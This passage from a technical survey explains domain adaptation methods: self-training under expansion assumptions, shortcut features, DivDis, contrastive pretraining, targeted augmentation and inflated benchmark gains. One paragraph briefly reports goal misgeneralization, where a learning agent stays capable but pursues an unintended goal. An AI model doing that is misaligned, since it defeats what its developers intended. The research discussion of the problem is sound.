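So every sufficiently small part of a class must have a neighborhood at least c times its size. If V is the set of mislabeled examples, its correctly labeled neighbors then make up a share of the class at least c − 1 times as large as V's. In the first row of the table, the mistakes make up 20% of the tumor patches and their neighborhood is the whole class, which is five times as large. In the second row, the neighborhood of the mistakes contains only the mistakes.

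The definition covers every small set because a developer does not know where the mistakes are. Strictly, the tumor patches in the table do not satisfy it, since a complete group has no neighbors outside itself. The first teacher's errors just happen to lie where they can be corrected. Patches with intermediate stains could connect the groups. A fully consistent student would then have to give all 1,000 patches the same label, and the second teacher's 800 correct pseudo-labels would outweigh its 200 wrong ones.

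Wei and colleagues also assume separation, meaning that inputs from different classes are rarely neighbors. Without separation, making predictions consistent between neighbors would spread labels from one class to another. They prove that, under these two assumptions, a classifier that fits the pseudo-labels and stays consistent between neighbors can correct wrong pseudo-labels and reach high accuracy on the true labels.

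Stronger augmentation enlarges neighborhoods, which favors expansion but can break separation. For example, changing the stain color connects dark tumor patches with pale ones, which helps if the label depends only on cell density. If stain determined the label, the same augmentation would connect tumor with normal tissue.

The assumptions also concern the whole population of possible inputs. In a finite training set, even similar photographs are usually too far apart to be neighbors, so the effect relies on the network generalizing smoothly between them. Wei and colleagues checked whether expansion is realistic using BigGAN, a network that generates photographs. They searched everything it could produce for correctly classified neighbors of misclassified images, and the examples they show are much closer to the misclassified images than anything in a sample of 100,000 generated images. This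 makes the assumption plausible for such images but does not test whether neighborhoods connect the subgroups in a new hospital's slides.

### A good enough start

Expansion and separation can hold even when self-training fails completely. In the earlier example with dense and sparse patches, the target data form two clean clusters. A source-only model that classifies patches by density gets every target label right in world A, where density determines the label, and every one wrong in world B, where stain determines it. Self-training reinforces the model's predictions in both worlds.

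A related theorem by Wei and colleagues shows that, without labels, a consistent classifier that assigns enough examples to each class can recover the true classes but not their names. In self-training, the names come from the source model, so theories of self-training usually require this model to be reasonably accurate on the target. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey, describes a result for a problem with d input variables. A number of unlabeled examples proportional to d/ε² is enough to come within ε of the lowest possible error rate, provided that the error rate of the initial pseudo-labels, which can't be measured without target labels, is below a fixed constant.

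When a shift is large, the source model may still be accurate enough on data that has shifted only part of the way. Suppose a single measurement separates two classes. In the source, class 0 lies between 0 and 1 and class 1 between 4 and 5, so the model puts its threshold midway, at 2.5. In the target, both classes have moved up by 3, to 3–4 and 7–8. The source model assigns every target example to class 1, and training on these pseudo-labels leaves the error rate at 50%.

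Now suppose there are also unlabeled data from two earlier stages, when the classes had moved by 1 and by 2. After the first move, the classes lie at 1–2 and 5–6. The old threshold still labels them all correctly, and retraining moves it to the middle of the new gap, 3.5. This threshold labels the data from the second stage correctly, and retraining on them moves it to 4.5, which separates the final target classes perfectly. A hospital whose scanner had aged over several years might be able to retrain on its archived scans in chronological order in the same way. Kumar, Ma and Liang analyzed such gradual shifts in 2020. Wei and colleagues note that this analysis assumes the distribution changes only slightly from one step to the next.

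### Shortcuts that hold only in the source

A shortcut, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the source data but not in the target data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) discusses X-rays of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Many of the patients already have a chest drain, a thin tube used to treat the condition. A classifier can learn to look for the drain and then miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

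One might expect a model that relies on a shortcut to produce biased pseudo-labels and become more biased by training on them. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, proved that the opposite can happen. They studied a linear classifier whose score is the sum of two parts, u from a real signal and v from a shortcut. The sign of the score gives the predicted class, and its size gives the confidence. In the target, the shortcut is independent of both the signal and the label, so v is just noise. Self-training minimizes the average of

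$$\exp(-|u + v|)$$

which is small when predictions are confident. Chen and colleagues show that minimizing this loss step by step gives the same result as renewing the pseudo-labels after every training step.

The effect of the noise depends on the strength of the signal. Suppose v is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For an example with a strong signal, u = 3, the average loss is (e<sup>−2</sup> + e<sup>−4</sup>)/2, or 0.077, with the shortcut and e<sup>−3</sup>, or 0.050, without it, so training reduces the shortcut's weight. For an example with no signal, u = 0, the loss is 0.37 with the shortcut and 1 without it, so training increases the shortcut's weight. This happens because even a random shift away from 0 makes the model more confident.

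The outcome depends on which kind of example dominates. Chen and colleagues proved that the shortcut's weight shrinks toward zero if the signal forms well-separated clusters in the target and the source model is fairly accurate there without relying too heavily on the shortcut. But even an accurate source model can move toward the shortcut if it already classifies most examples with extreme confidence. The loss on those examples is nearly flat, so they hardly influence training, and a small group of uncertain examples can pull the model toward the shortcut. The theorem excludes this case by requiring a continuous range of examples between the confident and the uncertain ones.

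Chen and colleagues then tested neural networks on data with artificial shortcuts. One task was to predict gender from photographs of celebrities, where hair color matched gender perfectly in the source but not in the target. Another was to classify handwritten digits, where the digit's color usually matched its class in the source but was unrelated to class in the target.

| Task | Source-only accuracy on target | After self-training |
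|---|---|---|
| Gender, with hair color as shortcut | 81% | 88% |
| Two groups of digits, with color as shortcut | 94% | 96% |
| Ten digits, color matches in 95% of source images | 82% | 91% |
| Ten digits, color matches in 97% of source images | 72% | 67% |

The last two rows differ only in the source data. A slightly stronger shortcut produced a worse starting model, and self-training on the same kind of target data then lost five points instead of gaining nine. A developer without target labels would have struggled to tell these two cases apart. All four targets were also built to make the shortcut uninformative, but in real target data it may still be partly correlated with the label.

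Chen and colleagues found that frequent relabeling gave better target accuracy for the same computing time. But Sagawa and colleagues suspect that relabeling in every batch can hurt, since FixMatch did worse than Noisy Student in their experiments. The two observations may be compatible, because Chen and colleagues started from a fully trained source model, while FixMatch generates labels from the beginning of training, when the model is still poor.

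### Keeping several explanations and buying a few labels

Self-training starts from one classifier and refines it. If the source data fit two explanations equally well, such as a collapsed lung and a chest drain, another option is to learn both and then find out which is right. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, does this with a network that has one shared encoder and several heads, each of which makes its own predictions. It minimizes

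$$\sum_i L_{\text{source}}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} I(f_i, f_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D\big(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The first term makes every head f<sub>i</sub> accurate on the labeled source data. The second is the mutual information between the heads' predictions on unlabeled target data, which measures how strongly those predictions depend on each other. The third keeps each head's class proportions on the target close to an expected value p(y), so that no head can differ from the others just by giving every target example the same label. The weights λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> are unrelated to the joint error λ.

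DivDis penalizes mutual information instead of rewarding disagreement because two heads can disagree on every target example while using the same feature in opposite ways. The penalty's effect depends on the composition of the target data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines the spurious ratio as the share of examples on which a shortcut gives the correct label. At a ratio of 0.5 in a balanced two-class target, the shortcut and the true rule are independent, so DivDis can assign them to different heads without incurring the penalty. In the dense and sparse patches at the new hospital, the density and stain rules always disagree, so the ratio is 0. Each rule's prediction then determines the other's, so mutual information is at its maximum and the penalty makes DivDis less likely to learn this pair.

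Once the heads differ, labels have to decide between them. DivDis asks for labels on the target examples where the heads disagree most and keeps the most accurate head. Lee and colleagues usually used two heads and 16 labels. They also derived how many randomly chosen labels are enough to find the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ, if its error rate is lower than the next head's by Δ:

$$m = \frac{2\,(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

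For two heads whose accuracies differ by 50 percentage points, 36 labels are enough to pick the better one with 95% certainty. This number does not depend on the size of the network or the input, because the labels are only used to select a head. But no number of labels can help if none of the heads has learned the right rule.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In their version, every labeled waterbird appears on water and every labeled landbird on land, so the background alone predicts the label perfectly. The unlabeled target data contain all four combinations of bird and background. On the combination with the lowest accuracy, standard training reached 7.0% and DivDis 82.4%. Standard training had no target data, however, so a better comparison is to train two networks independently and use the same selection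 step to pick the better one, which reached 36.0%. DivDis with four target labels also did better than two methods that trained directly on 128 target labels.

The advantage of DivDis was less consistent on other tasks. Lee and colleagues used celebrity photographs to build four tasks in which a shortcut perfectly predicted the label in the source data. Compared with standard training, DivDis raised worst-group accuracy by 27 to 51 points on three of these tasks but lowered it from 71.9% to 67.1% on the fourth. On the ordinary version of the celebrity benchmark, where the source data include some labeled exceptions to the shortcut, DivDis reached 55.0% worst-group accuracy. JTT, which gives extra weight to examples that a first model gets wrong, reached 81.1% when its developers tuned it on worst-group accuracy. DivDis gives no special weight to the labeled exceptions, although they are direct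 evidence against the shortcut.

The pneumothorax data contain a shortcut that arose naturally, and they allow a direct comparison with self-training. Lee and colleagues measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Method | AUC, patients with a drain | AUC, patients without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.904 | 0.717 |
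| Pseudo-Label | 0.904 | 0.721 |
| DivDis | 0.902 | 0.737 |

DivDis did best on patients without a drain but closed only a small part of the gap between the two groups. Lee and colleagues also sampled the unlabeled images so that half showed a drain, which requires knowing about the shortcut in advance and identifying it in the images.

On the tumor patches, DivDis reached 90.4% at the new hospital, while Sagawa and colleagues reported 86.7% for Noisy Student. The two results are not directly comparable because DivDis used unlabeled patches from the validation hospital and Noisy Student used unlabeled patches from the new hospital.

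A similar ambiguity arises for agents that learn from rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the problem as a system staying capable in new situations but pursuing an unintended goal. It suggests that shortcuts in image classifiers are examples, such as a network trained to detect pneumonia that may in effect have learned to recognize the hospital that took the X-ray. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the ACE algorithm generalized correctly in one test environment for this problem, and describes the result as a first step. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) assumes that the agent can train in situations where the intended goal and its substitute require different behavior, and that the reward there reliably favors the intended goal. Such rewards resolve the ambiguity in the same way as the target labels that DivDis requests where its heads disagree.

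## Self-supervised pretraining on source and target images

Self-training works only if the source model is already fairly accurate on the target. Self-supervised pretraining uses the unlabeled images before the network has seen any labels. The network learns features by solving a task built from the images alone, and then learns to classify.

Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, tested a common form called contrastive pretraining:

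1. Pool the unlabeled source and target images.
2. Make two randomly augmented copies, or views, of each image.
3. Train an encoder to give two views of the same image similar features and views of random images dissimilar features.
4. Add a class head and fine-tune the network on the labeled source images.

Unlike DANN's objective, the pretraining objective has no term for the difference between domains. Its assumptions lie in the choice of augmentations. SimCLR, a widely used version, crops, recolors and blurs each image to make two views, then trains the network to represent them more similarly to each other than to the other images in the batch. SwAV makes several crops of different sizes, assigns each view to one of a set of learned clusters, and trains the network to predict one view's cluster from another view. The crops can be as small as 8% of the image, so a view may show only a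 patch of fur or the tip of a tail.

### Four images

Shen and colleagues explain the method with four images: a clock sketch, a butterfly sketch, a clock photo and a butterfly photo. The sketches are the labeled source images, and the photos are the unlabeled target images. In the example, an augmentation can turn any image into any other with some probability. Real cropping never turns a sketch into a photo, but it can make the two hard to tell apart, and the probabilities represent this overlap.

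The following numbers illustrate the argument. The last column gives the probability that two views of one image differ in the way described.

| Change | One augmentation | Between two views |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | ρ = 0.425 |
| Domain only (clock sketch to clock photo) | 0.20 | α = 0.255 |
| Class only (clock sketch to butterfly sketch) | 0.15 | β = 0.200 |
| Both (clock sketch to butterfly photo) | 0.05 | γ = 0.120 |

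For example, two views differ in both domain and class if one view has changed both and the other neither, or if one has changed only its domain and the other only its class. The probability is 2 × (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.15) = 0.12. The symbols α and β are unrelated to the weights in earlier formulas.

The condition for success is that ρ is larger than α and β, and that α and β are both larger than γ, so changing class and domain together must be the rarest outcome.

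To calculate the features exactly, Shen and colleagues use a version of the contrastive loss that is easy to analyze:

$$L(\phi) = -2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{same image}}\big[\phi(x)^\top \phi(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{random images}}\big[(\phi(x)^\top \phi(x'))^2\big]$$

The first term rewards similar features for two views of one image, and the second penalizes similar features for random views. There are three ways to divide the four images into two pairs. The score of each division is the probability that two views of an image land in the same pair minus the probability that they don't.

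| Division | Views in the same pair | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clocks / butterflies | 68% | 0.36 |
| Sketches / photos | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| Clock sketch and butterfly photo / the other two | 54.5% | 0.09 |

These scores are eigenvalues of the matrix of view probabilities. If the encoder can output three features, the loss is lowest when one feature is constant and the other two encode the divisions with the highest scores. The size of each feature is the square root of its score.

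| Image | Domain feature | Class feature |
|---|---|---|
| Clock sketch | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Butterfly sketch | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Clock photo | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Butterfly photo | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The domain feature is 0.5 for both sketches, so a classifier trained on them separates them by the class feature alone. The same rule labels both photos correctly, so the target error is zero. But the domain feature perfectly distinguishes sketches from photos, which makes the divergence term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound as large as it can be. The bound therefore guarantees nothing about the target error.

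### When the condition fails

Now suppose an augmentation changes only the domain with probability 0.05, only the class with probability 0.20, and both with probability 0.15. It then turns a clock sketch into a butterfly photo more often than into a clock photo. The division into clocks and butterflies now has the lowest score, 0.09, so the encoder drops it and instead learns a feature that is 0.5 for the clock sketch and the butterfly photo and −0.5 for the other two images. A classifier trained on the sketches then mislabels both photos.

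The developer would see no warning, because the pretraining loss reaches the same minimum as before, the classifier is perfect on the source, and the photos still form two clean clusters. The choice of augmentations is an extra assumption that can't be inferred from the unlabeled data. On the dense and sparse tumor patches, for example, augmentations that change stain color, like self-training, help only if density determines the label.

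Shen and colleagues extended the positive result to a model with many classes and many images, in which random links connect images that can produce similar views. If the links satisfy the same condition, the target error shrinks as the number of images grows, and does so faster when γ is well below α and β. They call this model highly stylized, partly because it assumes that all images are equally common.

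They also constructed a case with two source and six target images in which contrastive pretraining has an advantage over standard training and DANN, even with identical augmentations. Two of the target images can't be reached by augmenting a source image. Standard training doesn't constrain the labels it predicts for them, and DANN can match them to the wrong class, so either method may mislabel a third of the target images. Contrastive pretraining can connect them to the source images through the other target images.

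A network trained on finite data may not find these ideal features. *Consistency of augmentation graph and network approximability in contrastive learning* (2025) splits the problem into finding the leading patterns of the graph that links similar views and finding a neural network that can express them. Informally, these patterns reliably reveal the clusters in the data. In the failed example, however, the clusters were also clean, and the error came from how the photo clusters lined up with the sketch clusters.

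### Comparison with feature matching and self-training

Shen and colleagues compared contrastive pretraining with DANN and SENTRY. SENTRY is a self-training method that raises the model's confidence on target images whose augmented copies get consistent predictions and lowers it on the rest. No network started from ImageNet-pretrained weights, so all methods learned from the same data.

The version of DomainNet used here has 40 kinds of object in photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art. Living-17 and Entity-30 divide ImageNet so that source and target contain different subtypes of each class. For example, the class "ape" might have gorillas in the source and gibbons in the target. STL→CIFAR transfers between two older collections of small photographs. The table gives target accuracy in percent. "Strong augmentation" means the augmentations used for pretraining.

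| Method | DomainNet | Living-17 | Entity-30 | STL→CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 26.67 | 60.17 | 52.68 | 44.83 |
| Standard training, strong augmentation | 37.68 | 63.29 | 52.52 | 57.40 |
| DANN, strong augmentation | 45.81 | 71.29 | 57.52 | 55.18 |
| SENTRY | 31.58 | 75.53 | 56.10 | 53.84 |
| SENTRY, strong augmentation | 25.82 | 74.53 | 58.90 | 43.71 |
| Contrastive pretraining | 44.91 | 75.12 | 62.03 | 75.41 |
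| Contrastive pretraining, extra domains | 51.73 | 82.00 | 65.90 | n/a |

On DomainNet, strong augmentation alone improved standard training by 11 points, and pretraining added another 7. On Entity-30, augmentation made almost no difference, and pretraining added about 9 points.

Contrastive pretraining and DANN have similar averages on DomainNet, but each does better on different targets. Averaged over the three possible sources, pretraining reached 59.9% on photographs, compared with 46.2% for DANN. DANN did better on sketches (48.3% to 39.2%) and clip art (50.5% to 42.3%).

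The comparison is biased in both directions. Shen and colleagues tuned the competing methods on target test labels but chose the pretraining settings without any labels, which favors the competitors. But they reported the competitors' accuracy at the end of training, when it had sometimes fallen. With the stopping point chosen by source accuracy, SENTRY reached 79.24% on Living-17 and 63.45% on Entity-30, ahead of pretraining on both. The competitors also trained for nearly twice as many passes through the data. When Shen and colleagues equalized the number of passes, SENTRY fell to 60.65% on Living-17, or 69.12% with strong augmentation. The results support their claim that pretraining is competitive with the other methods, but don't show that it is clearly better.

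Pretraining on different subsets of the images shows how much the target data contributed.

| Images used for pretraining | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training, strong augmentation) | 63.29 | 52.52 |
| Source only | 62.71 | 52.33 |
| Target only | 70.41 | 60.33 |
| Source and target | 75.12 | 62.03 |

Pretraining on source images alone didn't help, so the gains came from including target images rather than from longer training or a better objective.

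A developer can also pretrain one network on many domains and then fine-tune it for each task. Adding unlabeled images from related domains raised accuracy by about 7 points on DomainNet and Living-17 and 4 points on Entity-30. The other methods didn't receive these images, so this comparison is uneven.

### Evidence for the mechanism

In the four-image example, the features keep class and domain separate. To test whether trained networks do the same, Shen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on images of one class from two DomainNet domains to predict the domain of an image from its features. Its error was 7.5% with SwAV features and 13.6% with DANN features. SwAV therefore had nearly the same accuracy as DANN even though its features differ more between domains. DANN's features were not invariant either, since random guessing would give an error of 50%.

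They also compared the directions that linear classifiers use in feature space. The directions for class and domain were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity below 0.02), which is weak evidence on its own because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Stronger evidence comes from classifiers trained separately on source and target labels, which found related directions for the same class. The similarity was 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet, although perfect agreement would be 1.

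To estimate α, β and γ for real images, Shen and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two groups of augmented images, such as clock sketches and clock photos. A higher error rate indicates more overlap between the groups. On DomainNet, the average error was 27.4% when only the domain differed (α), 32.9% when only the class differed (β), and 25.1% when both did (γ). By this estimate the condition held, but α was only slightly larger than γ.

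They then fitted a formula to the target accuracy of SwAV on the twelve DomainNet transfers, measured relative to the worst transfer with the same target:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx (\alpha/\gamma)^{14.9}\,(\beta/\gamma)^{2.7}$$

The fit explained 78% of the variation (R² = 0.78). Similar fits explained 79% and 60% for two other contrastive methods, but only 21% on average for DANN and SENTRY. The large exponent on α/γ suggests that links between domains within a class matter most. Because the two exponents were fitted to only twelve transfers, the formula is better evidence of a pattern than a tool for prediction. The estimates also require target labels, so a developer without them can't check the condition in advance.

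Shen and colleagues also weakened the links between domains directly. They trained a classifier to tell source images from target images in four Living-17 classes where the two were relatively easy to distinguish. They then pretrained only on images that the classifier assigned to a domain with high confidence, which removed the ambiguous images that connect the domains. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than after pretraining on random subsets of the same size.

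### Natural shifts and targeted augmentation

Cropping and recoloring may connect sketches with photos but fail to connect images from different forest cameras. *Connect Later* (Qu and Xie, 2024) compared standard training with contrastive pretraining on two natural shifts. One was the tumor task, and the other was identifying 182 animal species in images from 48 wildlife cameras after training on images from 243 others. Qu and Xie measured performance on the animal task by macro F1, which combines missed animals and false identifications for each species and gives every species equal weight.

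On tumor patches, pretraining raised accuracy from 65.2% to 91.4%. On wildlife camera images, it raised macro F1 only from 30.4 to 31.2. Qu and Xie estimated the overlap between groups of images and suggest that this overlap explains the difference in gains.

| Task | α (domain differs) | β (class differs) | γ (both differ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.076 |
| Tumor patches | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.152 |

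For the cameras, β is smaller than γ, which violates the condition. But the difference is only 0.005, averaged over 15 randomly chosen pairs of groups, and α is still well above γ. This is also the less harmful violation, because the classifier in the four-image example still labels both photos correctly when β is the smallest of the three, though by a smaller margin. Shen and colleagues cite later work in which HaoChen and others prove transfer assuming only that α > γ.

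The small gain on the wildlife task may also have a simpler explanation. The network for that task was pretrained with SwAV on ImageNet, not on unlabeled wildlife images, whereas the tumor network was pretrained on unlabeled slides. The result therefore doesn't show how much pretraining on the cameras' own images would help.

Qu and Xie's remedy is to pretrain with generic augmentations and then fine-tune with ones designed for the particular shift. For the wildlife images, they cut out each animal and pasted it onto a background from another camera that had recorded the same species. For the tumor patches, they varied the stain colors.

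They also used simulated telescope data to test two astronomy tasks, identifying an object's type and predicting its redshift, which indicates distance. Only nearby, bright objects have labels in this data, and most target objects are distant and faint. For pretraining, they hid 60% of an object's brightness measurements and trained the network to reconstruct them. The targeted augmentation simulated how a labeled object would look from farther away by stretching its light curve in time and wavelength, dimming it and adding noise.

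| Task | Standard training | Pretraining | Targeted augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras (macro F1) | 30.4 | 31.2 | 36.1 | 36.9 |
| Tumor patches (accuracy, %) | 65.2 | 91.4 | 90.5 | 94.9 |
| Type of astronomical object (accuracy, %) | 61.3 | 67.8 | 67.5 | 79.9 |
| Redshift (error, lower is better) | 0.320 | 0.277 | 0.286 | 0.247 |

The standard training in this table used no augmentation. On the tumor patches, stain augmentation without unlabeled data came within a point of pretraining, so knowledge of how hospitals differ could also have produced most of the 26-point gain. On the wildlife images, nearly all the improvement came from targeted augmentation. On the astronomical objects, pretraining and targeted augmentation together gained 18.6 points, more than the 12.9-point sum of their separate gains.

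An eight-image example by Qu and Xie shows how pretraining and targeted augmentation can succeed together when neither does alone. Pretraining alone groups the target images correctly but assigns the wrong class to each group. Targeted augmentation alone turns the labeled source images into two of the six target images and leaves the other four unconstrained. When the two are combined, the augmentation determines the class of each group, and the pretrained features extend that class to the group's other images.

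Making generic augmentation stronger is a less reliable remedy. According to *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025), stronger augmentation first links a few images of a class, then connects the whole class, and finally links every image to every other. The paper's guarantees require only that the class be connected, and the strength needed for this depends on the number of images and their dimension. But strong augmentation can also link images of different classes. Qu and Xie suspect that such links are why hiding 90% of the measurements in the astronomy data gave no better target accuracy than hiding fewer.

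### Adding self-training

Contrastive pretraining can also supply the accurate starting model that self-training needs. In *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) combined SwAV with FixMatch on eight image datasets. They used no ImageNet backbones, used strong augmentation in standard training, and tuned all methods on held-out source data, as a developer could in practice.

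| Method | Average of eight datasets | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 48.90% | 56.50% |
| Self-training | 56.98% | 56.79% |
| Contrastive pretraining | 62.39% | 61.78% |
| Pretraining, then self-training | 67.59% | 65.25% |

The average gain from pretraining is 13.5 points, but it falls to about 9.3 without VisDA, a dataset that transfers from computer-generated images to real ones. Pretraining raised accuracy on VisDA from 20.9% to 63.5%. On the satellite images, where the shift is natural, self-training added only 0.3 points on its own but 3.5 points after pretraining.

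When labeled and unlabeled images came from the same distribution, self-training after pretraining added only 0.8 points on average. To explain this, Garg and colleagues analyzed a model with a reliable signal and a shortcut that predicts the label perfectly in the source but is pure noise in the target. Self-training after standard training succeeds if the signal is at least as strong as the noise, but accuracy can fall to chance if the signal is less than half as strong as the noise. Contrastive pretraining amplifies the signal relative to the shortcut but doesn't remove the shortcut, so a classifier trained on source labels still uses it to some extent. After this pretraining, however, the classifier is accurate enough for self-training to correct its errors.

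Garg and colleagues tested whether contrastive pretraining and self-training have the same separate roles in real networks. They froze each network's features and trained two linear classifiers on them, one with source labels and one with target labels. Contrastive pretraining raised the target accuracy of the classifier trained on target labels by about 14 points, so the features had improved. Self-training mainly helped the classifier trained on source labels. After contrastive pretraining alone, that classifier was still substantially less accurate on target images than the one trained on target labels. In the four-image example, by contrast, the sketch labels were enough to classify every photo correctly.

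## Standard adaptation benchmarks compared with geographic shift

Researchers have tested most adaptation methods on a small group of image benchmarks whose domains look obviously different. The oldest use digits. MNIST and USPS contain scanned handwritten digits at different resolutions, while SVHN contains house numbers cropped from street photographs, with color, clutter and parts of neighboring digits. The other common benchmarks show objects. The sizes below are rounded from counts in *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025).

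| Benchmark | Domains | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | Amazon product pictures, SLR camera, webcam | 31 | 4,100 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, ordinary photographs | 65 | 16,000 |
| VisDA | Computer renderings, real images | 12 | 280,000 |
| DomainNet | Photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics, quick drawings | 345 | 596,000 |

In Office-31, the main changes are in background, lighting and image quality. In the other three, the medium changes, but a bicycle has two wheels and a frame whether someone photographs, draws or renders it. Color and texture reveal the domain but little about the class, so a network can discard them with little loss of accuracy. Feature matching was designed for this situation. Even these benchmarks don't fit it perfectly, because class proportions also differ between domains. A DomainNet class can have anywhere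 from 10 to 901 images in a domain.

In 2016, Sun and Saenko's covariance penalty gained 2 points on Office-31. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim re-ran algorithms from 20 papers. They used the same backbone for every algorithm on each benchmark and tried 100 random settings of each algorithm for each pair of domains. The table shows target accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. MCC (minimum class confusion) penalizes target predictions that are split between classes.

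| Benchmark | Source-only | DANN | MCC | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 57.7 | 93.8 | 63.1 | 95.9 |
| Office-31, six transfers | 81.3 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.7 |
| Office-Home, twelve transfers | 62.6 | 65.7 | 69.8 | 69.8 |

These figures are optimistic because Musgrave and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy on labeled target images. Even so, 7 of the 29 methods and combinations they tried averaged lower on Office-Home than the source-only model. Success on digits also did not carry over to objects. STAR, for example, reached 95.0% on MNIST-M but scored more than six points below the source-only model on Office-Home.

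The same paper has no results for VisDA or DomainNet. In the pretraining comparisons described earlier, DANN gained about 8 points on DomainNet, and contrastive pretraining gained more than 40 points on VisDA. Sagawa and colleagues also used DomainNet to check their implementations.

### How reported gains become inflated

An adaptation method has settings, such as the weight of the domain loss, the learning rate and when to stop training, which are easy to choose with target labels. Suppose a method gives no gain on average, and its target accuracy under 100 different settings scatters around the source-only model's with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best setting will beat the source-only model by about 5 points. A researcher who uses target labels to find that setting can report a 5-point gain, but a developer without target labels who picks a setting at random should expect no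 gain.

*Parameter Reference Loss for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* warned in 2017 that tuning on target labels biases the reported accuracy. To find out how common the practice was, Musgrave and colleagues examined 49 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2021. Of the 35 papers with official code, 30 had code that selected models by accuracy on the full set of target labels, and three more used target labels in part. The papers rarely disclosed this. Six claimed to use a recognized method of tuning without target labels, but the code for five of them used target labels.

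Weak baselines also inflate gains. Authors seldom re-implement older methods, so they often compare a new algorithm, run with carefully chosen settings, against results obtained years earlier with less effort. Musgrave and colleagues compared the best algorithm's advantage in 2021 papers with the advantage in their own experiments. The table gives the advantage in percentage points for the pair of domains where it was largest.

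| Advantage of the best algorithm over | Reported in 2021 | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only model, Office-31 | 26.5 | 16.4 |
| Source-only model, Office-Home | 32.5 | 12.7 |
| DANN, Office-31 | 15.7 | 5.6 |
| DANN, Office-Home | 20.3 | 7.9 |

The re-run numbers are smaller even though these experiments also used target labels for tuning. However, all the algorithms shared one optimizer and one learning-rate schedule, and some might have done better with their own.

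Backbones can distort a comparison just as much. Sun and Saenko's source-only average of 70.1% on Office-31 came from AlexNet, a network from 2012. Musgrave and colleagues' source-only ResNet-50, a newer and deeper network, reached 81.3%. The two studies split the data differently, but the 11-point difference is larger than the 7.4 points that the best adaptation method added to ResNet-50. Comparing an adapted ResNet-50 with a source-only AlexNet would therefore mostly measure progress in backbones. *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark for shifts that include changed class proportions, re-implemented every algorithm with the same design choices to avoid this problem.

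Finally, comparisons on small benchmarks are noisy. Office-31 has only six pairs of domains, so a single pair can change a method's rank. Mussard and colleagues used software that repaints photographs in different artistic styles to create datasets with 25 transfers each, which cut the standard error of the average by about 73% compared with existing benchmarks. This makes rankings more precise, but only for shifts in style.

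### Tuning without target labels

A developer can replace target accuracy with a score that needs no target labels. One option that Musgrave and colleagues tested is information maximization:

$$\text{IM} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i)$$

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the vector of predicted class probabilities for target example i, N is the number of target examples, and H is entropy, which is 0 when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. The score is high when the individual predictions are confident and the model predicts all classes equally often.

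With two classes, a model that confidently assigns half of the examples to each class gets the maximum score, 0.69. A model that puts every example into one class scores 0, as does one that gives every example a 50% chance of either class. The score therefore detects these two failures, but a model that confidently swaps the two classes also scores 0.69. And if 90% of the target examples belong to one class, a perfect model scores only 0.33, less than a model that confidently but wrongly splits them evenly.

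Musgrave and colleagues also tested deep embedded validation (DEV) and soft neighborhood density (SND). DEV computes the loss on labeled source examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the target. SND gives a higher score when target features have many close neighbors. They used each score to choose the algorithm, settings and stopping point for eleven transfers, after discarding models whose source accuracy had fallen by more than 2%.

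| How the model was chosen | Average target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Target labels | 82.6% |
| No adaptation (source-only) | 71.5% |
| Information maximization | 68.7% |
| DEV | 67.5% |
| SND | 3.2% |

On average, adaptation with label-free selection did worse than no adaptation. The comparison is approximate because the source-only accuracies come from held-out target images, while the adapted models' accuracies come from target images used in adaptation. SND failed completely because it also gives high scores to networks that map all target images to a single cluster, and such networks can do no better than chance.

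Results improved when the researcher fixed the algorithm in advance and used the score only to choose its settings. When DEV replaced target labels for this purpose, MCC lost 3.3 points on average, less than it had gained on Office-31 or Office-Home. DANN lost 5.5 points, about as much as it had gained on Office-31 and more than it had gained on Office-Home.

*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark, uses a wider range of data, including text, tables and brain signals. It tests 20 simple methods that work on fixed features and several that train a deep network. For each method, an inner loop trains on part of the data and chooses the settings with a label-free score, and an outer loop measures accuracy on target examples that the inner loop never used. The deep networks gave the following target accuracies, in percent.

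| Method | MNIST and USPS | Office-31 | Office-Home | Brain signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 85 | 77 | 58 | 54 |
| DANN | 90 | 79 | 59 | 41 |
| Deep CORAL | 93 | 77 | 59 | 54 |
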